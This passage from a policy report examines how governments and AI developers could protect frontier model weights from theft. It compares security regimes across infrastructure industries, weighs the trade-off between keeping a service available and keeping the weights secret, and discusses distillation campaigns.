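Infrastructure programmes are more useful for practice break-ins. Government "red teams", which imitate hostile attackers, already test infrastructure companies and defence contractors free of charge. Some draw on classified intelligence about how China and Russia operate. Their tests can also last longer than commercial ones, which typically take two or three months. CISA's team once spent eight months on a single federal agency. At an AI developer, a red team could try to copy the weights and see whether anyone noticed.

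Demand for these teams exceeds supply, and CISA's teams lost staff in early 2025. Developers may also hesitate to let officials attack their networks. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with exercises in which the government's testers work openly alongside the company's defenders. These exercises would build trust and reveal weaknesses, but they can't show whether the defenders would have spotted a thief without advance warning.

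### What a developer has to reveal

Most of this help requires a developer to show the government information it would rather keep secret. Mitch and colleagues distinguish information about attackers from information about defenders. A company reveals little about itself by reporting the internet address an attack came from, but to get advice on its defences it might have to disclose its plans for foreign data centres, the weaknesses its own tests have found and how it handles its weights. A spy could use these disclosures to find the company's weak points, and an agency that helped every developer would hold such information about all of them.

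The government can't promise that its own networks are safe. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. A developer might also worry that disclosing weaknesses to get help would attract scrutiny from regulators.

Several arrangements reduce these risks. A developer and the government can agree before a test what the testers may touch and who will see the results. CISA anonymises companies' voluntary reports before sharing them, although with so few frontier developers, a well-informed reader might guess which one had been attacked. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives legal protection to companies that share information about threats. It was due to expire in September 2025. Earlier that year, Mitch and colleagues urged Congress to make clear that the act covered AI developers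 and AI-specific weaknesses.

### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to share the models themselves. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers could ask whether a model still in development counted as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide with the help of classified tests of the model's hacking abilities. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

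The order thus covers unreleased models, and it subjects the government's access to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The inclusion of insider risk is welcome, because an official with access could leak a secret as easily as an employee could.

But the order doesn't specify which requirements are appropriate, who will check that officials follow them or what happens if a model leaks. It also creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer would have to seek a remedy under a separate agreement or another law. In *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, the law firm Cooley advises participating developers to make sure their own confidentiality and security procedures can handle government access.

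The order leaves open what "access" means, and the risk to the weights depends on it. If officials only send questions to a model on the developer's servers, the weights stay where they are and the added danger is mostly that somebody misuses an account. If the government runs its own copy, it has to match the developer's security, and a thief has a second place to steal the weights from. According to a legal analysis on Inside Privacy, the access is limited, the order doesn't define "covered frontier models", and its practical effect will depend heavily on how the agencies carry it out.

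The length of access was also disputed. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. If the government held a copy, the three-week theft imagined earlier would fit within 30 days but not 14, though a faster theft could fit within either.

Other parts of the order could widen access further. It directs CISA to help infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals and community banks, obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. Both measures could help keep services running, but each new user adds an account that a thief could steal, and a list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to any hacker.

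Developers can decline to take part, because the order bars using its framework to create mandatory licensing or advance approval of models. Little else in the order would help them guard their weights. Its opening section promises to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but most of the later instructions concern the security of government and infrastructure networks. The section on crime directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That priority would not cover a spy who bribed an administrator to copy a model onto a drive, although laws against stealing trade secrets would still apply.

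## How existing infrastructure regimes have protected secrets

An infrastructure agency could vet a developer's staff, test its network by attacking it and write rules about who may read the weights. The best evidence of whether it would do so comes from industries that already have such overseers. If those overseers cared only about keeping services running, their rules would rarely mention theft.

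### RAND's comparison of security regimes

Mitch and colleagues based their four options for AI on a comparison of existing US regimes. They looked for regimes that apply mainly to private organisations and differ in who runs them, what they protect, whether firms must take part, and how compliance is checked. They count seven regimes, but their overview lists eight.

| Regime | Industry | Run by | What it mainly protects |
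|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) | Chemicals | Government | Dangerous chemicals and the sites that hold them |
| NERC Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards | Electricity | Industry and government | The high-voltage grid |
| Atomic Energy Act and reactor rules | Nuclear power | Government | Reactors and nuclear material |
| National Industrial Security Program (NISP) | Government contractors | Government | Classified information |
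| DFARS clause 252.204-7012 | Defence contractors | Government | Sensitive but unclassified defence information |
| FedRAMP | Cloud companies | Government | Federal agencies' data |
| HIPAA | Health care | Government | Patients' records |
| PCI DSS | Payments | Industry | Card data |

Five of the eight regimes exist mainly to keep information from the wrong people. This proportion is weak evidence about infrastructure law in general, because the researchers chose regimes that guard sensitive data or physical assets. But it does show that the government and industry bodies have often written secrecy rules for companies in designated sectors.

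In all five, the information belongs to or concerns somebody other than the company that holds it. A hospital may lose little when a hacker copies a patient's file, so the law gives the hospital a reason to protect it. Developers own their weights, so they are closer to chemical and nuclear companies, which the study says may spend too little on security because the public would bear most of the harm.

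Mitch and colleagues found four elements in every regime: a capable overseer, security requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. Where one was weak, fewer firms complied and security had more gaps. Even a regime that has always been about confidentiality can protect secrets badly, as happened with HIPAA, the health privacy law, which had a weak overseer for years. HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, but between 2010 and 2023 the number of investigators fell by 30 percent, at one point to 60, while complaints and breaches rose. The health department at first relied mostly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records.

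Requirements can be strict or flexible. NISP prescribes detailed procedures for handling classified documents, and one security manager said the detail made them easier to follow. CFATS set 18 outcomes, such as deterring theft, and let each chemical site decide how to achieve them. Strict rules are easier to enforce but can encourage companies to comply on paper without improving security, while flexible rules need inspectors who can tell a good security plan from a poor one. Few inspectors have yet had the chance to learn what makes a good plan for protecting model weights.

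Companies can also pass checks without being secure. In the payment card industry, researchers found that some of the scanning tools used to check merchants missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses received certificates. Overseers also rarely use their harshest penalties, and usually give a company time to correct its failings. That is reasonable for a clinic with poor passwords, but riskier if a foreign intelligence service is already looking for a way in.

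The study couldn't establish which regime produces the best security because there is too little public data on how well the regulated companies resist attacks. Political compromises also shaped each regime, and Mitch and colleagues warn against copying any of them as best practice. They interviewed 17 people, few of whom worked at AI companies, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration. The comparison is therefore more useful for explaining why companies fail to comply than for predicting whether a compliant company could keep out spies.

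### Electricity

The electricity rules come closest to covering only uptime. After a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, the industry set up a body to promote reliability, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Its standards were voluntary, and some companies ignored them. Congress made standards enforceable in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the first eight cybersecurity standards in January 2008.

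These standards apply to equipment according to its effect on the grid. Under the test given in FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), a device is covered if its loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes of the device being needed or malfunctioning, harm a facility that the grid needs to operate reliably. Having a spare doesn't exempt a device.

A similar test for AI might cover the servers that answer a hospital's queries. It would leave out a storage system that held an unreleased model, because stealing the model would not disrupt any service within 15 minutes and might not do so for over a year.

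Companies then rate their equipment as high, medium or low impact, with stricter rules for higher ratings. For instance, a control centre that runs at least 1,500 megawatts of generation in one connected grid must be rated at least medium. FERC's auditors found that some companies had left small generators out of this total, even though a single company may run more than 500 of them.

Rating facilities by impact makes sense for power stations, because losing a small one matters less than losing a large one. It would be a poor way to protect model weights, because a full copy on a neglected test server is worth as much to a thief as the copy that serves millions of customers, and is probably easier to steal.

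But one of the electricity standards, CIP-011, is about secrecy. It requires companies to have a documented programme for protecting information about the computer systems that control the grid. *CIP-011-3 R1* (Mejia, 2026), a set of slides by an analyst at the regional body that oversees Texas, lists this requirement among the year's enforcement priorities. The requirement seems likely to last, since FERC (2026) includes a newer version of CIP-011 in a list of updated standards.

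In a 2018 case, regulators fined a US utility $2.7 million over a data leak that disrupted nothing. Morgan Lewis' *Data Exposure by Vendor Leads to $2.7 Million NERC Penalty for Utility* reports that a contractor copied sensitive data from the utility's network to its own, against the utility's policy. Some of the data then sat on a public server for 70 days. SecurityWeek's *US Energy Firm Fined $2.7 Million Over Data Security Incident* reports that more than 30,000 records were exposed and that anyone could read them without a password. The records included the names and network addresses of the utility's servers.

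The utility learned of the leak only because an outside security researcher reported it. Logs on the contractor's system recorded attempts by unknown computers to access the data. The regional regulator, WECC, found that the utility had failed to classify the information properly because it thought this unnecessary for a system not yet in use. WECC also found that the utility had failed to make sure the contractor protected the information. The utility agreed to pay $2.7 million for two violations.

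Penalties of that size are rare, and according to Morgan Lewis, they usually follow disturbances in which customers lose power. So the regulators were willing to treat a leak about as seriously as a blackout. The power company Duke faced a $10 million penalty for nearly 130 violations of the same family of standards, according to the law firm Willkie (2019). That is about $77,000 per violation, compared with $1.35 million in the leak case, although the penalties also reflected how serious the failures were.

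The regulators, however, called the leak serious because of the risk to the grid, since an attacker could have used the records to enter the utility's network and plant malicious software. CIP-011 protects secrets that would help someone cause an outage. It would probably not apply if a thief copied a utility's valuable forecasting software, which reveals nothing about how to attack the grid.

The case is a warning to developers that store weights with a cloud company. Once the contractor had copied the data, the utility could no longer see it or control who read it. FERC's 2025 audits suggest that the problem persists, since two of their three main lessons concern relying on third parties and using cloud services. This leak came to light because a stranger found the data on a public server, but developers cannot count on discovering a stolen model that way, because a spy would be very unlikely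 to leave it in public.

The overall record is hard to interpret. FERC's 2025 audits found that most of the companies' security procedures met the mandatory requirements, but that possible violations and security risks remained. RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026) reported more than 800 cases of noncompliance that year with just five of the CIP standards. WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) reported that self-reported CIP violations in the western region rose 50 percent in four years, with notably more problems with software updates and physical security. The increase may mean that security got worse, or that companies became better at finding and admitting their mistakes.

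None of these figures counts stolen secrets. NERC received only one report of a qualifying cyber incident under its reporting standard over the same year, according to RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026). After Volt Typhoon's long stay inside a small utility, the lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has got in, though it may reflect a real lack of intrusions.

### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must prevent both radioactive releases and theft. Its rules require power stations to withstand sabotage, and the few fuel plants that handle weapons-usable material to withstand attempted theft as well. Mitch and colleagues add that operators must report events that could compromise the security of a facility or its material, and that the commission focuses its inspections on sites with repeated or serious problems. It can also suspend or revoke the licence a plant needs to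 operate.

The commission controls Safeguards Information, a category of unclassified details about how a site protects itself, such as the layout of its alarms and the plans of its guards. Employees may see the information only if they need it for their work and have passed a background check, and someone who discloses it unlawfully can face criminal charges. As in the electricity industry, the information is secret mainly because it would help an attacker. An AI developer would want similar protection for the plans of its own defences, which it may have to show to officials, but its weights are a different kind of secret because they are what a thief would be trying to steal, rather than just information that would help with the theft.

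The design of uranium enrichment centrifuges is a closer parallel to model weights. The US government classifies this technology, and a company can use it only after its plant receives a security clearance. A commercial plant therefore sells enrichment to power companies while keeping the centrifuge design secret, much as an AI developer sells a model's answers without releasing its weights.

In the best-known theft of such designs, Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to the enrichment company Urenco, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the 1970s, where they became the basis of a nuclear weapons programme. The case doesn't test American rules, but it shows that copying a secret from a civilian energy business can do enormous harm without stopping the business, since Urenco still had its designs and could go on enriching uranium. Pakistan needed years of engineering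 and a supply of foreign parts to use the designs, whereas someone who stole model weights could start using them as soon as they had suitable computers.

Another way to choose which industries need protection is by the risks they pose. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes the term "security-critical" for sectors where the risks to national security are extreme. The paper counts frontier AI among these sectors, along with civilian nuclear power, aviation and some biological research that could be misused, and bases its proposed AI incident rules on those for the other three. An unreleased model would fit the "security-critical" label more easily than the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure.

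### Chemicals

CFATS protected chemical sites for terrorism reasons. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of one, so an attack that released toxic gas was an obvious worry. But thieves could also take chemicals and make a weapon elsewhere, and the programme treated theft and diversion as a separate danger. (Diversion means getting hold of a chemical by deception, for instance by posing as a customer.)

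The separate category affected which sites had to register. A site had to report its chlorine to the government if it held at least 2,500 pounds that could escape, or at least 500 pounds in containers that someone could carry off. The lower figure presumably reflects what a terrorist could do with a stolen cylinder in a crowded place. Registration didn't depend on the site's importance to the economy or on how its closure would affect customers.

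CISA's rules against stealing chlorine are the clearest sign that an infrastructure agency can regulate theft even when its aim is not to keep production going. A similar rule for AI could apply to any model above a certain level of dangerous ability, whether or not customers used it. That ability would be harder to measure than the weight of a chemical, which is one reason the strictest of RAND's options relies on the amount of computing used in training.

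Chemicals are also easier to guard than weights because stealing them leaves a shortage. If someone takes 500 pounds of chlorine from a plant, a careful stocktake should reveal the loss. Weights can be stolen by copying, so a developer could find all of its own copies in place after a theft. To detect the theft, it would have to record each time a person or program read the file and look for reads that had no good explanation. A capable intruder might delete those records.

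The CFATS background checks caught a few suspicious applicants, but nobody knows what they would have done. The programme did worse on computer security. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that Homeland Security hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites in more than a decade. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in 2023, so CISA can no longer enforce its rules.

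### The defence industry

The defence industrial base is one of the sixteen designated sectors, but its main cybersecurity rules are about keeping secrets. NISP covers classified information. For sensitive unclassified information, such as many technical drawings, the Pentagon relies on a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, which requires contractors to follow NIST Special Publication 800-171. The publication's stated aim is to protect the confidentiality of such information. A week-long factory stoppage might violate a contractor's delivery terms without violating these rules.

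CMMC, the Pentagon's certification scheme, exists to check that contractors do what they have promised. It has three levels:

- Level 1 covers basic contract information, and companies assess themselves every year.
- Level 2 covers more sensitive information and applies the 110 requirements of the NIST document. Depending on the contract, the company either assesses itself or hires an accredited outside assessor, every three years.
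- Level 3 is for information that the most capable foreign attackers are likely to want. It adds 24 requirements, and government assessors do the checking.

The Pentagon created the scheme because letting contractors vouch for their own compliance had not worked. In 2019 its inspector general audited a sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently apply the required controls. According to Mitch and colleagues, the failings included missing multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), poor handling of known software flaws and weak protection of the sensitive information.

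The remedy has been slow. The Pentagon published the final rule for the current version of CMMC in October 2024, five years after the audit, and in July 2026 it suspended the outside assessments that were meant to replace trust. Cost is part of the problem. Many firms with fewer than 50 employees say the security rules keep them out of defence work because they have no security staff of their own. Frontier developers are much richer, so cost is less of an obstacle for them, but they are also freer to refuse a contract whose terms they dislike.

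The defence industry shows that designated sectors can get rules that protect secrets, not only rules about continuity. It is weaker evidence that such rules would protect a developer's weights. The defence rules protect the Pentagon's information, and they may not cover a model that a company built with its own money. Section 1513 would close that gap only for systems the Pentagon acquires. The 110 requirements also suit documents that a company can keep away from most of its staff and machines, which a developer can't do with weights it uses to serve customers.

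### Telecommunications

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, showed that spies can take a great deal of information from a designated sector without disrupting its services. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA announced that Chinese hackers had broken into several telecommunications companies. The hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about wiretaps that American courts had ordered. The White House later said the hackers had breached nine American companies.

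The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would have learned quickly of an outage that serious, because it requires carriers to report interruptions that last at least 30 minutes and exceed a set number of lost user-minutes. An intruder who copies call records without interrupting service does not trigger this requirement.

Congress has required telecom carriers to protect the confidentiality of customer information since 1996, and the FCC has rules on reporting breaches of it. But carriers had no detailed, compulsory security standards with regular audits, like those for the grid. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law already obliged carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. Under new leadership, it withdrew the ruling that November and said it preferred voluntary cooperation with the companies.

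Salt Typhoon is the closest of these cases to the theft an AI developer fears, because a foreign state wanted the information itself. The victims included some of the largest companies in the country, with far bigger security teams than most utilities have. Designation as critical infrastructure brought warnings and voluntary partnerships, but it didn't keep the hackers out. Call records are spread across old networks that thousands of employees and outside firms help run. A developer can keep its weights in fewer places and limit who can read them, so the carriers' failure doesn't prove that a developer would fail.

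### Designation and the rules that follow it

Electricity and defence are both designated as critical infrastructure sectors, but their overseers try to prevent different losses. The differences come from the separate laws and contracts that govern each industry, so designation doesn't itself cause a regime to neglect secrets. Some of these laws are much older than the present system, such as the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which Congress passed nearly half a century before it defined critical infrastructure.

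Those laws and contracts mostly reflect what the people who wrote them had reason to fear. Blackouts led to reliability standards, while the Pentagon demanded confidentiality because it was worried about its own documents. Chemical regulators were thinking about terrorists, so they covered theft as well as explosions. If Congress writes AI rules after a long outage at a major developer, it will probably concentrate on backup power and spare capacity. Rules written after a confirmed theft of weights would look quite different, even if the same agency enforced them.

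The existing regimes give less reason for confidence about results. Auditors found basic failings among defence contractors and health care providers, whose rules had always been about secrecy, and the utility in the 2018 case learned that its data was online only when a stranger told it. A President who designated AI as critical infrastructure could direct the lead agency to prevent theft, but the agency would also need inspectors to test developers' defences themselves. Without them, the agency might not learn how weak those defences were until stolen weights were found elsewhere.

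## Where keeping a model available makes it easier to steal

Even if a regulator is determined to protect weights, some ordinary ways of keeping a service running give a thief more chances to steal them. An AI developer that starts serving its model from a second data centre normally has to put another full copy of the weights there. A power company can make a blackout less likely by building a second control centre without revealing much that anyone would want to copy.

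### Why the weights stay online

People keep some of the most valuable secrets in computing on machines with no network connection. Owners of cryptocurrency can store their keys offline in a "cold wallet", and the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites can keep their most important keys offline permanently. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) makes both comparisons and explains why the company couldn't treat model weights the same way.

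A commercial model's weights have to be on machines that customers can reach over the internet. Those machines have to decrypt the weights before using them, so encrypting the stored file doesn't protect the weights while they are in use. Researchers also need the weights on the clusters where they train new models. OpenAI acknowledged that anyone who compromises the machines and procedures that provide this access is likely to be able to steal the weights.

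Developers have not announced a way round this problem since May 2024, and weights may now have to go to more places. In October 2023 OpenAI said it gave the weights of its proprietary models only to Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. By 2025 OpenAI had a programme for working with foreign governments, and it promised in the programme's security policy that nobody would get access without its direct approval. It added that some advanced models may be too risky to host in certain places.

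### The arithmetic of copies

Suppose a developer runs its model at *n* sites, each with a complete copy of the weights, and any one of them can keep the service going. At a given moment each site is working with probability *a*. In a given year, each site has a probability *p* of losing its copy to a thief. If the sites are independent of one another, the probability that the service is up is

1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*

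and the probability that the weights are still secret after a year is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

One working site is enough to keep the service running, but the weights stay secret only if no site is breached. The table uses illustrative values of *a* = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01, though a real developer would find *p* especially hard to estimate.

| Sites | Service up | Downtime in a year | Weights still secret after a year |
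|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 3.7 days | 99.0% |
| 2 | 99.99% | 53 minutes | 98.0% |
| 3 | 99.9999% | 32 seconds | 97.0% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | Practically none | 90.4% |

The second site removes nearly all the downtime and lowers the chance of keeping the weights secret for a year by about one percentage point. The third lowers that chance by about as much but removes less than an hour of downtime a year, and any site after that removes only seconds. A developer with ten sites would have a 60.5 percent chance of keeping its weights secret for five years, although few models would still be worth stealing by then.

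Large developers mostly add sites because they need the computing power, so the extra copies of the weights would exist even if nobody had planned for an outage. The calculation matters more for a regulator considering whether to require spare sites, or for a customer who demands them in a contract.

The assumption of independence is also unrealistic, because a company normally runs much the same software everywhere. According to RAND's 2024 study of model weights, OpenSSL, which much of the internet relies on for encryption, had 21 reported high-severity flaws in nine years. Flaws like these can cause outages as well as thefts. The WannaCry ransomware, for example, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

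Suppose, then, that half of each site's risk comes from software that all the sites share. At any moment there is a 0.5 percent chance that a shared fault has stopped every site, and each site also has a 0.5 percent chance of being down for reasons of its own. Divide the yearly risk of theft in the same way. The two formulas become

0.995 × (1 − 0.005^*n*) for the service, and 0.995 × 0.995^*n* for the secret.

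Two sites now give 99.5 percent availability and a 98.5 percent chance that the weights stay secret. With ten sites, availability is still 99.5 percent, but the chance of secrecy falls to 94.6 percent. With two sites the service is now down for about 44 hours a year instead of 53 minutes, and adding more sites, however many, won't reduce that downtime by much.

The weights are more likely to stay secret than before. A thief needs only one copy, so a flaw that opens all ten sites does no more harm to secrecy than a flaw that opens one. But this result assumes that the total risk at each site stays the same, which probably understates the risk of shared software. States can use one flaw in common software against many targets, so a developer whose sites all run the same programs may face a higher *p*.

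The developer could run different software at each site, so that one fault would not stop them all. This would restore most of the benefit to the service, but a thief could then choose the weakest of ten different systems.

Using different products helps secrecy when a thief has to get past all of them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to turn the highest of RAND's security levels into a detailed standard. Its part on *Security Architecture* requires a connection between two facilities to pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers. If each device has a 1 percent chance of failing to keep its traffic secret, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01 percent. But if each device works 99 percent of the time, the connection works only 98 percent of the time, because a fault in either device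 breaks it. Keeping the model at two sites side by side improves availability but doubles the risk of theft.

### How fast the weights can leave

Because model weights are large, a developer can slow their theft by limiting the speed of outgoing connections, however the thief got in. A terabyte is eight trillion bits, so it takes about 2.2 hours to send over a connection that carries one gigabit a second, and the thief may have finished before anybody has read the alert. At one megabit a second it takes about 93 days, which gives the defenders much longer to notice. Both speeds are much slower than a large data centre's ordinary connections.

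Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating ASL3 protections* says the limits restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold the weights, and that security systems can block traffic that uses an unusual amount of bandwidth. Anthropic called the limits "preliminary" and didn't publish the rates. It hopes eventually to set them so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would struggle to finish copying the weights before being noticed. Setting the limits had the side benefit of forcing Anthropic to work out how data was leaving its systems.

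These controls were part of a standard aimed mainly at attackers who don't work for a state. Anthropic's policy at the time explicitly excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a forum post, quotes this exclusion and disputes whether the company met even this standard. Outsiders can't settle that dispute without knowing the limits and who can change them.

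In one arrangement RAND describes, approved researchers can run any code on a server that holds the weights, but the server sends out no more than a suggested 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, one terabyte would take about 285 years to send. RAND also suggests giving each researcher a monthly quota of one gigabyte and setting a hard limit on the number of accounts, such as 50.

The quota gives less protection if a thief can make do with less than the full file. A thief who controlled all 50 accounts could remove a terabyte in 20 months. RAND warns that a model can still perform well when each weight is cut to four bits. If the developer stores its weights at 16 bits, that reduces the terabyte to 250 gigabytes, which the thief could remove in five months. In some designs, different parts of the model handle different inputs, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous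 abilities. The thief could remove a quarter of the 250 gigabytes in less than six weeks. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part of their weights is at most a tenth the size of the file.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely effective and only a minor inconvenience, while others thought they would not stop thieves and would seriously obstruct legitimate work. The two groups may have had different uses in mind, since researchers studying a model's internals need far more data than customers who want answers.

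Heavy customer traffic makes it harder to prevent theft by limiting a service's total output. A hypothetical service that sends out a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, transmits four megabytes a second, enough to carry away a terabyte of weights in under three days. The developer can't set a much lower limit on the whole service without cutting customers off, but it can limit each machine separately. If a thousand machines share the work equally, a thief who controls one and keeps within its normal output would need nearly eight years, but one who controls them all through a flaw in their shared software would still need under three days. The thief would also have to disguise the weights as answers, and RAND recommends watching for large amounts of output that no human could read.

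Emergencies sharpen the conflict. If fire destroys a data centre, the developer may want to start the model somewhere else within the hour, but a one-megabit connection would take three months to deliver each terabyte. The developer could keep a copy at the spare site in advance, but that would give thieves another place to steal it from. It could also keep a fast connection ready, but a thief might find a way to use it. The standard in Thiergart and colleagues' *Security Architecture* requires encrypted physical media for any transfer between protected sites that is too big for the limits. A courier might deliver the drive the next day, which would be soon enough for most businesses but not for a hospital that needs the model that night.

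### Backups, maintenance and isolation

Backups present the easiest of these conflicts to resolve. A developer needs at least one, because a fire or a malicious employee could otherwise destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. But people may guard a backup, like any extra copy, less carefully than the original.

The developer doesn't need to run the model from a backup, though, so it can store the backup encrypted and offline. It can also split the decryption key using Shamir's Secret Sharing, which OpenAI mentions, so that several people must combine their shares to rebuild it. Suppose there are five shares and any three can rebuild the key. If each share has an independent 1 percent chance of being lost and a 1 percent chance of being stolen, the chance of losing the key is about 1 in 100,000, and so is the chance of a thief obtaining it. With a single key kept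 by one person, each chance would be 1 in 100.

Splitting a secret into parts can improve both availability and secrecy, whereas copying it whole improves availability but weakens secrecy. Splitting doesn't help with the copies that serve customers, because the machines have to reassemble the weights to run them. Some security measures also make backups less dependable. At RAND's highest security level, a developer would have no way to recover a lost key, so anything encrypted with it would be lost too.

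Remote maintenance is harder to make safe. When a service fails at night, the quickest repair is usually for an engineer to log in from home with broad access, but this route also attracts thieves. RAND describes an attack on the password company LastPass in which the intruder got into an employee's home computer through a flaw in its media software. A fix had been available for more than two years. The intruder then recorded the employee's password as it was typed and used it to reach sensitive company material.

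From its middle security level upwards, RAND recommends making such access slower. At least two people have to approve any change to sensitive code, and any sensitive action requires a prior security review, which may cause a significant delay. Engineers who run critical services often keep an emergency account that skips such steps, but RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass the second approval. Anthropic also requires two people to authorise access to its weights. A developer can reduce the conflict between security and availability by paying for enough staff to have two qualified people awake at all times, which a frontier company can afford.

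Isolation protects weights best when nobody outside needs them. RAND's highest security level would keep weights on a network with no outside connection "except for production use", meaning when they are serving customers. In 2024 RAND's researchers thought that nobody could yet reach that level and that serving customers within it would take more research. OpenAI objected to the word "airgap" because it hides the design compromises involved. Since managing computers requires access to them, the company preferred to let sensitive systems work offline where possible and to isolate the networks that manage them too.

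Thiergart and colleagues would isolate weights more completely. Their standard requires each protected "enclave" that holds weights to stay within one facility. In *Open Questions*, they concede that this could restrict or prevent training across several sites if they can't find a safe way to connect them. Machines that train a model together normally exchange updates every few seconds or minutes. One speculative alternative in the standard is to exchange them once a day on physical media. Keeping an enclave in one building also makes its work easier to interrupt. If an enclave had been in one of the Amazon data centres that drones knocked out in March 2026, it would have stopped working too.

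### Whether to keep running under suspicion

If a monitoring system detects unusual traffic from machines that hold the weights, the developer can disconnect the machines, which will interrupt the service. It can also keep them running while it investigates, but someone might steal the weights in the meantime.

Operators of industrial plants usually prefer to keep them running, because an abrupt stop can damage equipment and endanger people. They may run a compromised plant by hand until they can stop it safely. RAND's highest security level instead favours secrecy over availability. For example, if a serious fault occurs on an isolated network that serves customers, staff may not connect an outside device to diagnose it, even if this means a longer outage. OpenAI suggested research into remote "kill switches" that could isolate a data centre, or wipe its data, if the company suspected a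 break-in.

If a day's outage costs a developer and its customers $50 million, and a theft would do $5 billion of harm, using such a switch is worthwhile when there is more than a 1 percent chance that it will prevent a theft. But if alarms of that strength come once a week and each takes a day to investigate, the service will be down for 52 days a year and customers will leave. The developer needs more accurate alarms before it can shut down the service in response to them.

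A kill switch is also useful to a saboteur, who can stop the service by making the developer believe that a thief is inside. If the switch wipes the data, the disruption is worse because the developer has to restore the weights from a backup. A switch that only cuts the connection is safer, and a still milder response would be to block large transfers but allow short answers. If outbound traffic is limited to one megabit a second, a thief can take only about 11 gigabytes a day, so the developer can usually spend a day investigating before deciding whether to use the switch.

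A government may want a developer both to protect its model from theft and to keep it available, and these aims can conflict. In his national security memorandum of June 2026, President Trump offered willing AI companies help with security and told officials to help stop others from stealing, copying or compromising advanced models (Government Executive, 2026). According to the headline of The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, he also ordered the military to "never let a vendor pull the plug". That order was presumably meant for commercial and political disputes. If it also applied to security emergencies, a developer that saw its weights leaving a military system might need permission to stop the transfer.

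### Copying through the front door

The conflict between availability and secrecy is greatest in distillation, which is training a new model on another model's answers. Someone can collect those answers by using the service, without breaking into anything. An outage would stop the copying, as would keeping the model unreleased.

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, he wrote that foreign entities, mostly based in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. They used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions).

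Copying a model by collecting its answers is difficult to stop. Anthropic said that Chinese companies had conducted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of 667 per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. Google reported an attack on Gemini that used only 100,000 queries. Limits on outbound data are no use against this kind of copying, because the answers are what the company sells. If Anthropic's 16 million answers averaged 1,000 tokens, they came to about 64 gigabytes of text, a small fraction of the size of a large model's weights.

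The distiller also gets less than a thief would. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios said that the resulting models lack the originals' full capabilities. (The newspaper describes the distillers as cracking into American networks, but the Lawfare passage is about accounts and prompts.) The copies can still do harm. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes his warnings that they can seem to perform comparably on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, and that their makers can deliberately remove security protocols.

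According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the memorandum commits the government to telling American companies about the tactics and actors involved, helping the companies coordinate with each other, and developing best practices with them. The government will also "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. These commitments impose no penalties and don't require anyone to limit a service.

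Coordination matters because a distiller banned by one company can open accounts with another. Companies have been reluctant to exchange information about fraudulent accounts because they are unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to share. The article's author works for an organisation that has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to clarify this, as the agencies did for cybersecurity information in 2014. In April, a House committee also advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require officials to identify the distillers within 180 days, list them publicly and consider export restrictions. The bill would allow the President to impose sanctions but not require it. Developers like penalties of this kind because they fall on the distiller and leave the service as open as before.

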